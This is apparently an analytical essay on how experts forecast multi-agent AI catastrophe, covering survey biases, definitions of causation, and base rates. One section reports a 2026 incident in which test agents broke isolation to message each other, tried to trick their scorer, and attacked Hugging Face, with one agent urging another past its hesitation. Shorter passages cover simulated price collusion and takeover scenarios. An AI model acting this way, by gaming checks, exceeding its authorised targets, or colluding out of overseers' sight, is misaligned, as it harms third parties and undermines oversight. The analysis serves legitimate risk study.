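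| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | For example, a city-wide power cut |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | For example, hospitals unable to function |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | For example, several cities without power |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | For example, several countries without power |

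Under the instructions, experts had to rate a risk that could do several kinds of harm by the highest level any of those harms reached. Trading agents that wiped out $100 billion would reach the top level without hurting anyone. On a literal reading, so would grid-balancing agents that cut the power in two countries for an afternoon. The other seven columns list more harms that count as top-level, including a worldwide loss of privacy and permanent authoritarian rule. Two experts who both gave 10% may therefore have had different events in mind.

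The experts answered once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risk. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and affordable efforts to reduce it. The organisers deliberately kept the second description short and accept that experts may have pictured different policies.

### Limits on the multi-agent figure

Saeri and colleagues give exact probabilities for only some of the 24 risks. The probability for multi-agent risks appears only in their charts, but the numbers in the text limit what it could be.

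With mitigation, all 24 risks had at least a 5% average probability of catastrophe by 2030. Five stayed above 10%, but multi-agent risks were not among them, so their probability must be between 5% and 10%. Under business as usual, it must be higher. Saeri and colleagues name the four risks that mitigation reduced most, and the smallest of those reductions was 8 percentage points, for misalignment. Multi-agent risks are not among the four, so mitigation presumably lowered their probability by no more than about 8 points, which means it was at most roughly 18% under business as usual.

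| Risk | Experts who rated it | Probability of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Multi-agent risks | 109 | Between 5% and about 18% | Between 5% and 10% |

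The business-as-usual figure for misalignment is also a calculation, from the 9% that remained and the 8 points that mitigation removed.

Eighteen risks reached 10% under business as usual. The printed numbers are enough to identify nine of them, and the other nine are among the remaining 15 risks. Multi-agent risks may or may not have reached 10%.

At least with mitigation, the comparison with misalignment is tighter than the wide ranges suggest. The average for multi-agent risks was somewhere between about four points below the average for misalignment and about one point above it. So when asked about both, experts rated them as broadly similar in size. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasters leave out multi-agent catastrophe because they consider it negligible. It doesn't rule the idea out, because the respondents had all said they knew about the subject, and someone who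 thinks a risk is negligible may never study it.

Dangerous capabilities, the category at the top of the table, is a less useful comparison because it is so broad. Its description covers AI systems that can deceive, design weapons, manipulate people, attack computers or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from criminals, misaligned systems or failures. A network of agents that used such abilities to attack a power grid would fit both this category and multi-agent risks.

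Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval for each of the five risks with the highest average severity. The interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and all five are between 9 and 13 points wide. They come from bootstrapping, which draws thousands of new panels at random from the experts who answered and records how far the average moves. The intervals therefore measure how much the result depends on which experts took part, not how far the whole panel may be from the truth. With 109 raters, the interval for multi-agent risks under business as usual is probably about as wide, so a gap of three or four points between multi-agent risks and misalignment would mean little.

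All 272 experts also picked up to three risks that worried them most, whether or not they had claimed to know about them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and the fifth-placed risk had 21.6%. Multi-agent risks were not in the top five, so they had at most 21.6%. If everyone had used all three picks and the picks had been spread evenly, each risk would have had 12.5%. *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, from the trade news site PPC Land, gives 18% for misalignment. That figure needs some caution because the article also lists fraud as the leading concern at 27%, which is the figure for weapons and cyberattacks.

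Few people have commented on the multi-agent estimate. Saeri and colleagues mention multi-agent risks only once in the main text of their paper, as an example in a passage about who should be held responsible. PPC Land's article discusses most of the high-scoring risks at length but doesn't mention interacting agents. Someone looking for a published probability of multi-agent catastrophe could easily read both and conclude that none exists.

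### Averages of belief

Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as panel means of subjective probability. A few very high answers can raise a mean substantially. If nine experts give 5% and a tenth gives 80%, the mean is 12.5% but the median is 5%. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean was nearly twice the median. Tournament organisers usually report medians, which may partly explain why tournament estimates for 2030 are much lower than this study's, in addition to the tournaments' stricter death toll.

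As a check, Saeri and colleagues note that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", or a factor of ten. They cite a Metaculus question on whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This is weak support, because an estimate of 10% is within a factor of ten of every probability from 1% to 100%. The Metaculus question also sets different thresholds from the study, with a thousandth of the deaths but twice the financial loss, and it covers AI as a whole, so it can't confirm or correct the estimate for any one risk.

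Saeri and colleagues published five comments on multi-agent risks, chosen to represent the rest. One expert feared that society would come to depend so completely on millions of agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. Another worried that groups of very capable agents would divide up work and exploit weaknesses faster than people could react. Neither comment gives a probability or explains how the risk could lead to a million deaths. In a comment on misalignment, one expert did argue from a measured trend that by 2030, AI systems should reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and that this would be enough for a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. Five comments are too few to show that misalignment forecasters generally have better evidence.

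Saeri and colleagues did not assess the chance that at least one of the catastrophes occurs, and the panel's figures are compatible with a wide range of values. Suppose one person held all the panel's beliefs. If the smaller dangers could become catastrophic only in futures where dangerous capabilities did too, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%. If 18 risks of 10% each were independent, it would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If this person put the chance of a multi-agent catastrophe at 10%, its probability given that some AI catastrophe occurs would be 47% in the first case and 12% in the second.

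It is unclear whether the study's risk categories overlap. In the main text, Saeri and colleagues explain that the Repository's compilers filed each risk under its most relevant type without treating the types as mutually exclusive, and they give an AI-assisted bioweapon as an example that fits two. In the supplement, they write that the taxonomy was meant to be mutually exclusive and cover all risks, which the study needed so that experts would rate clearly distinct risks. They may mean only that each risk was filed under one type, even if it also fits others. But the experts were judging future events, and they were not told to count each catastrophe only once. One expert described multi-agent systems as a catalyst for other risks, which suggests that some of the same imagined disasters appear under several types.

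### What naming an outcome does to its probability

The study has a multi-agent estimate because the category was on its list of risks, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that a list can change the probabilities people give. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using the example of a car that fails to start. They showed participants a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to sort everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. Participants estimated how often each branch would be the cause, including a last branch for "all other problems".

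One group saw a tree with six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the rest of the engine, and vandalism. They attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had given those three branches a total of 39%, so "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Most of the missing probability went to the remaining named branches, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

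Professional mechanics showed the same effect. They gave about 22% to the remaining causes when these were grouped into a single "other" branch and about 44% when they were listed separately, though the mechanics must have known about causes such as starter motor faults. The abstract of *Fault Trees* also reports that a branch seemed more important when the researchers split it into two. Adding more detail to the branches had only small effects.

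In *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, Hirt and Castellan (1988) offered a more charitable reading, in which people refile a missing cause rather than forget it. Someone who thinks of a bad starter but sees no branch for it may reasonably put it under the battery, since either fault can keep the engine from starting. Similarly, a respondent to an AI survey who imagines two military systems provoking each other could tick "war" if there is no option for interacting agents. Forgetting would make the total for AI catastrophe too low, whereas refiling would leave the total unchanged but hide the multi-agent part.

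Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description A calls up a certain amount of evidence in its favour, its support s(A), and the probability that a person gives to A rather than an alternative B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The important assumption is that support can grow when a description is broken into the cases it includes. If A consists of the separate cases A₁ and A₂, then s(A) is no larger than s(A₁) + s(A₂), and usually smaller, because people don't think of every case when they read the general description. In one experiment, people put the chance that a randomly chosen death has a natural cause at 58%. Others who judged the parts separately gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total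 of 73%.

For example, a hypothetical forecaster asked only about "AI catastrophe" thinks of rogue systems and terrorists. She assigns a support of 5 to catastrophe and 95 to no catastrophe, so her answer is 5%. When a questionnaire lists misalignment, misuse and interacting agents separately, she assigns them support of 3, 2 and 2. The total for catastrophe is now 7 against 95, which raises her answer to about 6.9%, although neither the world nor her knowledge of AI agents has changed.

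This doesn't show which answer to prefer. In the experiment about deaths, the longer list led to more accurate estimates, since natural causes account for more than nine-tenths of deaths in the United States. For rare events, a longer list can make estimates less accurate, because people may find a little support for every item and end up with a total that is far too high.

The fault-tree results suggest that respondents to Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey would have given more probability to a sixth scenario about interacting agents than they allowed for it within "other". Experts in the Delphi study instead had a separate 100 points for each of the 24 risks, so adding multi-agent risks to the list did not reduce the points available for misalignment. Listing multi-agent risks could still have raised the estimate for them by prompting experts to think about cascades and collusion.

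The wording of the risk descriptions could also have affected the estimates. The description of dangerous capabilities uses the phrase "mass harm" twice and lists eight kinds of ability, and the one for weapons and cyberattacks also mentions mass harm. Experts gave these two risks the highest probabilities of catastrophe. The description of multi-agent risks names mechanisms but not the damage they could cause. Experts may be right that weapons are more dangerous, but support theory predicts some difference in the same direction even if they aren't.

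### The pull towards equal shares

For each of the 24 risks, respondents divided points among five levels of harm. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued that people who divide probability among options start from equal shares and then adjust towards what they believe, but not far enough. The probability they assign to an event therefore depends on how many options they are given, a bias called partition dependence. In five studies, Fox and Clemen found that the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, though leading experts in decision analysis also showed it. They also found that it persisted where earlier explanations of the fault-tree results, including the one based on ambiguous branches, could not fully explain it.

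A simple formula expresses the idea:

P = λ/n + (1 − λ)s

Here n is the number of options, s is the probability the person would give after full consideration, and λ measures the pull towards equal shares. The person reports s exactly if λ is 0, and gives every option the same share, whatever they believe, if λ is 1.

Suppose an expert believes the chance of catastrophe is 1%, is given five levels of harm and has a λ of 0.4. An equal split would give each level 20%, so the pull toward it contributes 0.4 × 20%, or 8%. The expert's belief contributes 0.6 × 1%, or 0.6%. The expert therefore writes down about 8.6%, more than eight times what they believe, without meaning to exaggerate.

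No one has shown that experts in the Delphi study were drawn towards equal shares, and its results rule out a pull as strong as λ = 0.4 across the panel. A pull that strong would make the average probability of catastrophe at least 8% for every risk, even if every expert considered catastrophe impossible. The average for competitive dynamics with mitigation was 7%, so λ can have averaged at most 0.35 among the experts who rated that risk, and it would reach 0.35 only if all of them thought the true chance was zero. One expert on discrimination described putting 70 points on substantial harm and 30 on severe harm under business as usual, with none on the other three levels, which shows little sign of a pull towards equal shares.

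A weaker pull remains possible and would still matter. The table shows the belief implied by a panel's stated average, assuming that the formula holds and that everyone has the same λ.

| Stated average | Belief if λ = 0.1 | Belief if λ = 0.2 | Belief if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% | 1.3% | Not possible |
| 7% | 5.6% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| 21.5% | 21.7% | 21.9% | 22.1% |

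The bias pushes small probabilities up and has almost no effect near 20%, the equal share. If λ were 0.2, the figure of 5% to 10% for multi-agent catastrophe with mitigation would correspond to beliefs between 1.3% and 7.5%, while the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would hardly change. The risks would stay in the same order but look more alike than the experts think they are. Beliefs of 1% and 9%, for example, would be reported as 4.8% and 11.2%, which reduces a ninefold difference to just over twofold.

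Misalignment experts used the same five levels, so the scale is no reason to expect multi-agent risks to score higher or lower than misalignment. But a pull towards equal shares would bring the two scores closer together whatever the experts believed, which weakens the earlier inference that experts consider the two risks similar in size.

The formula alone doesn't support the scale as the explanation for the gap between this study's estimates and those from the tournaments. A tournament participant who gives a single probability is dividing 100% between two options, the event and its absence. The equal share is then 50%, and a λ of 0.4 would turn a belief of 1% into 20.6%. Tournament forecasters gave far less than 1% for 2030, so their λ must have been close to zero. Either they are much better at resisting the pull toward equal shares, or people don't think of a single probability as a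 division into two. The difference in thresholds and the choice of participants remain simpler explanations.

An experiment could measure how much the scale contributed. Researchers would ask similar experts the same question about multi-agent risks, randomly assigning each expert a scale with three, five or ten levels of harm and keeping the definition of catastrophe the same. If the experts' considered belief is 5% and λ is 0.2, the three groups' average answers should be about 10.7%, 8% and 6%. If λ is zero, all three averages should be 5%.

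## Overlap with misalignment and misuse

A catastrophe can have more than one cause. Suppose misaligned agents work together to shut down a country's power grid, which none of them could have done alone. Both their misalignment and their interaction were necessary for the disaster. Forecasters have to decide whether to count such a case as a multi-agent catastrophe before giving a probability, and the experts in the Delphi study had to decide without guidance.

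### Four definitions and one set of beliefs

There are at least four reasonable places to draw the boundary:

- Presence: many AI agents took part in the events that led to the catastrophe.
- Necessity: the catastrophe would not have happened without interaction among agents. This is the working definition.
- Necessity without misuse: interaction was necessary, and nobody deliberately used AI to cause harm.
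- Interaction alone: interaction was necessary, and neither misalignment nor misuse was involved.

Each definition is stricter than the one before it, and each suits a different purpose. Presence is the easiest to check after a catastrophe, because investigators only have to count the agents. Necessity covers the catastrophes that people could prevent by keeping agents apart. Leaving out misuse suits a forecaster who cares about accidents. Interaction alone covers the danger that would remain if developers solved alignment and governments stopped all misuse.

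An invented example illustrates how much the choice of definition matters. A forecaster imagines 1,000 possible futures, and AI causes a catastrophe in 100 of them. The table sorts those 100 by cause and shows how many count as multi-agent under each definition.

| How the catastrophe happens | Futures | Presence | Necessity | Necessity without misuse | Interaction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
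| Misaligned AI, interaction not necessary | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misaligned agents, interaction necessary | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Misuse, interaction not necessary | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse, interaction necessary | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction alone | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Malfunction in a single system | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 43 | 33 | 8 |
| Probability | 10% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 0.8% |

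The forecaster could honestly publish any of the four probabilities in the bottom row, and the highest is more than seven times the lowest.

The overlap also affects the figures for other causes. Misalignment plays a part in 55 of the 100 catastrophes, misuse in 25, necessary interaction in 43 and malfunction in 12. These figures add up to 135 because 25 catastrophes count under both misalignment and necessary interaction, and 10 under both misuse and necessary interaction.

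A total of 135 can be correct if each number means "catastrophes that would not have happened without this cause", because one catastrophe can count under several causes. For example, if a drunk driver skids on ice and crashes, a sober driver or a dry road might have prevented the crash, so it belongs in the statistics for both alcohol and ice. A pie chart would be wrong because it would show these overlapping numbers as separate shares.

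When shares must add up to 100%, their sizes depend on where the forecaster puts the overlapping cases, as in the earlier example of 100 futures. A forecaster who checks for misalignment, then misuse, then malfunction, then multi-agent interaction gets shares of 55%, 25%, 12% and 8%, respectively. One who checks for interaction first gets 43% for interaction, 30% for misalignment, 15% for misuse and 12% for malfunction.

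### Hard cases for the necessity definition

A forecaster who settles on necessity still has other decisions to make, such as whether to count copies of the same model as separate agents. If a thousand copies of a misaligned model cooperate, some people would call them a thousand agents and others would call them a single AI system acting in many places. Suppose 15 of the 25 futures with misaligned, interacting agents involve only copies of one model. Treating the copies as one agent would then lower the forecaster's figure from 4.3% to 2.8%.

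Another difficulty arises when a second cause would have produced the same catastrophe if the first had not. Suppose agents managing a power grid misread each other and cause a blackout that kills a million people, but a faulty controller would have caused the same blackout an hour later. The interaction was not strictly necessary for the deaths, yet almost any investigator would blame it. The forecaster could instead ask whether the catastrophe would have happened exactly when and how it did without the interaction. But that test makes nearly every detail necessary, including many that nobody would call a cause.

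Some researchers define the category by prediction instead of necessity. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, study group failures that "cannot be predicted from any single agent in isolation". They simulated 15 such risks, repeating each condition over several trials. Seller agents with no explicit way to coordinate came to keep prices high, and warnings against collusion often failed to stop this kind of behaviour while it remained profitable. In group discussions, the majority's view tended to win even when the moderator began by opposing it. Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards on individual agents are not enough to prevent such failures. Their simulations are good evidence that groups of agents can fail in ways that single agents do not, but none of the simulated failures came close to a catastrophe.

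The prediction test and the necessity definition can classify the same catastrophe differently. Suppose two military agents each retaliate against every provocation when tested alone. Anyone could predict that they will escalate when they meet, so their war would fail the prediction test, but it would meet the necessity definition because it could not happen without interaction. Under the prediction test, fewer futures will also qualify as emergent as testers learn to foresee more group failures, so the forecast probability will fall even if the danger stays the same.

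The simulated sellers are also hard to classify under the strictest definition. If their owners wanted high profits and didn't care how the agents made them, the agents were aligned with their owners, and the harm to buyers came from interaction alone. If the owners had told the agents not to collude, the same behaviour was misaligned. A forecaster using that definition would have to treat identical price-fixing schemes differently depending on whether the owners had prohibited collusion.

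### A separate risk

Researchers also disagree about how to classify multi-agent risk, and so about which definition makes sense. Andrew Critch, who published the estimate for an automated economy, has made the best-known case for treating it as a separate risk. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction but no single person or AI system is the cause.

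Critch defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that is not very sensitive to which agents carry out which parts of it. His examples include wars and economies. In one group of stories, automated companies form a self-sustaining network much like the economy in his estimate. The process behind these stories is competitive pressure to produce. If one company holds back, another takes over its role and the network carries on. Correcting the goals of any one company would therefore change little, so Critch wants researchers to study the process as well as the agents.

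Critch and Stuart Russell also treated interaction separately in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI. They sorted risks by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately. Their illustrative stories include unplanned interactions among many AI systems and deliberate misuse.

One objection to Critch's stories is that an aligned company would join the same network and produce just as efficiently, but would use its earnings to benefit its shareholders. It is unclear when such a company would start to act against their interests. If none did, people would still own and control the economy's output, so a story that ends in extinction seems to need misalignment somewhere. One answer is that each company could serve its shareholders faithfully while adding a little to pollution that eventually kills them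 all. This would happen only if the shareholders and everyone else failed to agree on a limit.

This dispute affects some definitions much more than others. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example accepts the objection and moves 5 of the 8 interaction-alone futures into the group with misaligned, interacting agents. The figure for interaction alone drops from 0.8% to 0.3%, but the figure under the necessity definition stays at 4.3%, because those futures still needed interaction. So people who disagree about Critch's theory could still agree on a forecast if they used the necessity definition.

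There is little evidence that such processes exist in the form Critch describes. One reader asked for a study of a single process, covering its cause, the evidence for it and how it changes the ways AI might cause disaster. Such a study would help forecasters more than another story about extinction, because those stories don't show how often competitive pressure has overcome attempts to restrain it.

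### A catalyst for other risks

One expert in the Delphi study took nearly the opposite view, calling multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. The expert thought existing remedies would work on them. Better tools for understanding AI systems would deal with agents that invent private languages, and controls on deployed systems would deal with agents that coordinate cyberattacks.

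On this view, the useful number is the factor by which interaction multiplies each of the other risks. In the worked example, misalignment causes 55 catastrophes, 30 of them without any contribution from interaction, so interaction multiplies that risk by about 1.8. It raises misuse from 15 to 25, a factor of about 1.7. If agents never interacted, and no other catastrophes replaced the ones this prevented, 57 of the 100 would remain, so interaction raises the total probability from 5.7% to 10%. Someone who holds a pure version of this view would also expect interaction alone to cause no catastrophes, so their probability under the strictest definition would be zero.

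Other experts on Saeri and colleagues' panel each linked multi-agent risks to one particular danger rather than to all of them. One suspected they could be a "key mechanism" by which people lose their agency and autonomy, which is another of the 24 risks. Another described a "multi-agent misalignment risk", in which the goals that emerge from a group of systems depart from what people intended. That expert listed the multi-agent category under the title "Ineffective alignment of AI with human values and goals". A third was less worried about the first AGI suddenly taking over than about many coordinated systems slipping out of human control, which could count as misalignment, multi-agent risk or both.

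The study's descriptions allow all these readings. Misalignment covers "AI systems that act in conflict with ethical standards or human goals or values", and a group of agents can do that even when each of them works as intended. Saeri and colleagues explain how to separate two other overlapping risks. Harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon belongs under weapons and cyberattacks, while harm that could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident belongs under dangerous capabilities. They give no such rule for multi-agent interaction, and they placed the comment about 100 or 200 linked agents that nobody could audit among the remarks on transparency, not those on multi-agent risks.

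Only a few people made these remarks, so we can't infer from them how the 109 experts who rated multi-agent risks were split between the readings. But the remarks show that an average of those ratings may combine answers to different questions. An expert who saw interaction as a catalyst might have given a high figure for everything it makes worse, or a low figure for what it does by itself.

### A slow process in society

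Other writers, including Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), expect the danger to come from gradual changes in society. In Saeri and colleagues' summary of the argument, the present distribution of power depends on economies, states and cultures needing people's work, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and voters can remove a government. If AI replaces people in each of these roles, these checks may weaken without anyone deciding to abolish them.

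The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew a related distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive catastrophe comes from an abrupt event such as an AI takeover. In an accumulative one, smaller harms weaken political and economic institutions until a shock that society might once have survived causes a collapse.

Slow processes like these only partly overlap with multi-agent catastrophe. Agents might trade, negotiate and govern among themselves until people have no role left, an outcome that requires interaction between agents. But a government could also replace its police and civil servants with obedient AI systems and stop needing its citizens' consent, even if those systems never interacted. That outcome would not be multi-agent under the necessity definition. It would count as misuse if the government meant to oppress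 people, but would fit none of the six groups in the worked example if the government only wanted to save money.

Saeri and colleagues mention gradual disempowerment when discussing why some risks, such as power centralisation and inequality, persist after mitigation, but they do not connect it with multi-agent risks. They acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture the study's severity thresholds for security-related harms than for gradual social change, which could affect the estimates. Forecasters who think of multi-agent catastrophe as a slow process may therefore give it a lower probability than those who picture a sudden cascade, even if they consider it just as dangerous.

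### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 offers a real case for testing the four definitions. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It ran the tests with reduced safeguards and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages. Many went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

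METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, which OpenAI had not intended. They were trying to trick the program that scored their work, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it operated.

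The incident easily meets the presence definition if every running copy counts as an agent. Most of the activity came from a single research model, so someone who counts all copies of a model as one agent might count only that model and the few others that took part.

It is harder to show that multiple agents were necessary. METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. One agent acted as a coordinator, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that could be traced back to its assignments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also concludes that the agents could do far more by pooling their work than any one of them could alone. However, OpenAI's technical report describes an early step that two agents completed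 independently on the same night, so single agents could do part of the work.

Whether interaction was necessary also depends on what has to be explained. An intrusion involving 700 agents obviously required many agents, but a single agent might have broken into Hugging Face in some smaller way. METR's findings call for some caution because it relied heavily on AI agents to read the very long transcripts and warns that those agents were often unreliable. But OpenAI reached the same conclusion about the group's abilities, so the necessity definition probably applies to the attack as it happened.

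The incident also qualifies when misuse is excluded. OpenAI describes the attack as dangerous actions "that no human directed". Its staff had told the agents to exploit software, but only in a test and only against the assigned targets.

OpenAI identified four patterns of misalignment behind the attack, so it does not count as interaction alone: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The last two are also forms of interaction. In one exchange, an agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI treats adopting other agents' goals as misalignment, but Hammond and colleagues could call it collusion, because the agents cooperated at someone else's expense.

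It is also hard to say whether the behaviour was emergent in Huang and colleagues' sense. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and believes this resulted from training agents to work together. A close observer of that training might have predicted that agents would try to contact each other, though perhaps not that hundreds would divide up the work.

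If a similar attack one day caused a catastrophe, it would belong among the 25 futures in which misaligned agents needed to interact. In the July attack, the agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The incident is useful for testing definitions but provides little evidence of how probable a catastrophe is. Both METR and OpenAI describe it mainly in terms of misalignment, so it would probably not appear as a multi-agent failure in a list that allowed only one cause per incident.

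### Whether vagueness explains the gap

Unclear boundaries don't seem to explain why multi-agent forecasts are rare, because misalignment has unclear boundaries too. Ord, Carlsmith and the Future Fund each forecast a different version of misalignment without agreeing on a definition, and anybody could do the same for multi-agent catastrophe.

Nor did vagueness stop the Delphi experts from rating multi-agent risks, although it made their answers harder to interpret.

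The problem may nevertheless be worse for multi-agent catastrophe. In the worked example, counting every catastrophe that involves misalignment gives 5.5%, about 1.8 times the 3% that remains after leaving out those that also needed interaction. For interaction, the necessity definition gives 4.3%, more than five times the 0.8% from the strictest definition. The gap is larger because most of the example's catastrophes involving interaction have a second cause, while most of those involving misalignment don't. These proportions are invented. They would be roughly right if the catalyst view is correct, but quite wrong if Critch's processes are common and need no misaligned agents.

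A sevenfold range is small compared with the gap between Ord's and Fodor's estimates for unaligned AI. A forecaster worried about the boundary could publish all four figures from the table, and they would still span a narrower range than the experts' estimates for misalignment.

The order in which people sort causes seems a better explanation than vagueness alone. Researchers usually first ask whether the AI had the wrong goals or a person had bad intentions. Once they find either, they label the catastrophe accordingly and have little reason to consider another label. In the worked example, this habit reduces the number of catastrophes attributed to interaction from 43 to 8. METR and OpenAI's descriptions of the July attack fit the pattern. Both organisations document the interaction in detail but present the incident as a misalignment problem.

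This explanation is an inference. None of the forecasters discussed so far has cited vagueness or sorting order as a reason for leaving out multi-agent catastrophe, although Critch's remark that multipolar risks are harder to make definite is close to the first. The explanation is also incomplete, because sorting misalignment first would make the multi-agent figure small, but forecasters could still publish it.

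### The case for a single total

Some forecasters may have good reasons not to split the risk by cause. The total is enough for many decisions. A government deciding how much to spend on preparing for AI disasters, or how much food to store, can use a 10% probability of catastrophe without knowing which causes contributed. Splitting the total also requires judgements about causes, which are likely to be less reliable than the total.

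Separate figures are also easy to misread. If newspapers printed 55%, 25%, 43% and 12% for the four causes in the worked example, many readers would be puzzled, and some would add up the corresponding probabilities and conclude that the total risk was 13.5% instead of 10%. Forcing the figures to add up to 100% avoids this but hides an arbitrary choice about how to count the overlapping cases. People also tend to give more probability to outcomes that a questionnaire names, so asking about interaction separately might raise the estimates without making them more accurate.

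These objections also apply to misalignment and misuse, but forecasters still separate those, partly because they call for different remedies. Developers can try to train AI systems to have the right goals, while access controls and policing make misuse harder. The value of a separate multi-agent estimate therefore depends largely on whether interactions between AI systems need their own remedies.

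The Delphi expert who called it a catalyst thought that existing remedies would be enough. Huang and colleagues' simulations suggest otherwise, because warnings to individual agents often failed while the setting still rewarded bad behaviour. After the July attack, OpenAI announced stricter alignment requirements and closer monitoring of its models' reasoning, steps it might also have taken after misconduct by a single agent. But it also promised to isolate its test environments more thoroughly. In the worked example, perfect isolation would prevent 43 of the 100 catastrophes. Readers could not see this if a forecaster published only the total of 10%, or assigned every overlapping case to misalignment or misuse.

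## The lack of base rates

Once forecasters have defined an event, they usually ask how often it has happened before. They collect similar past cases into a reference class, and the share of those cases in which the event occurred is the base rate. Someone estimating whether a new restaurant will survive for five years might learn that about half of new businesses do, start from 50%, and then adjust for the location and the owner's experience. Careful forecasters try several reference classes, because each fits the question badly in a different way, and they trust the result more when the classes agree.

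No multi-agent AI catastrophe has happened, so forecasters have no exact precedents. They can estimate a base rate from that absence, or from a broader set of events that includes market crashes involving trading programs, bank failures, blackouts and smaller AI incidents. The broader set provides more cases, but they are less similar to the event being forecast.

### What an empty record can show

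Suppose the event has the same probability p every year, and that what happens in one year has no effect on the next. The chance of n years without the event is then (1 − p)^n. If p were very high, a long quiet period would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians commonly reject any p that would give the quiet period less than a 5% chance. The highest value that remains is the 95% upper bound:

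p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Companies have deployed AI agents widely for about three years. If none of those years had a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of one is 63% a year. A forecaster who also counts trading programs as agents could count the years since the stock market crash of May 2010. Interacting programs have caused no catastrophe in those 16 years, which lowers the bound to 17%.

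These figures are limits, and the true probability could be one in a million. To estimate it, the forecaster needs a further assumption. Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula, adds one imaginary year with the event and one without it, which gives 20% after 3 years without the event and 5.6% after 16. A later variant adds half a year of each, which lowers the estimates to 12.5% and 2.9%. Both formulas use the same record, so the difference comes entirely from the imaginary years they add.

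The bounds are also too loose to rule out any estimate that people seriously propose. The Delphi panel put multi-agent risks with mitigation at 5% to 10% over five years, which is between 1% and 2% a year. The upper bound would fall to 2% a year only after about 150 years without a catastrophe.

Both bounds assume a constant risk, which is doubtful while the number of agents is growing. If that number doubled every year and the risk grew in proportion, the past three years would be equivalent to only 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 years at the present level of risk, and the bound would be 82%. The 17% figure also depends on starting the count just after the crash. Counting the crash's paper losses as a catastrophe gives one event in the 17 calendar years from 2010 to 2026, which raises the bound to 25%.

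Misaligned AI hasn't taken over the world in the past three years either, so the same calculation gives the same 63% for misalignment.

### Trading programs

Writers on multi-agent risk most readily mention the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as an analogue. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs were among the first buyers. During the crash, trading volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its earlier level, and because the program's target was a share of volume, it sold faster as trading increased. By 2:45 p.m. buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start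 of the day, and the price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes.

The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and over the next 23 minutes they rose 6.4%. But more than 20,000 trades in individual shares went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. The exchanges cancelled such trades in 286 securities, according to the SEC, the American stock market regulator.

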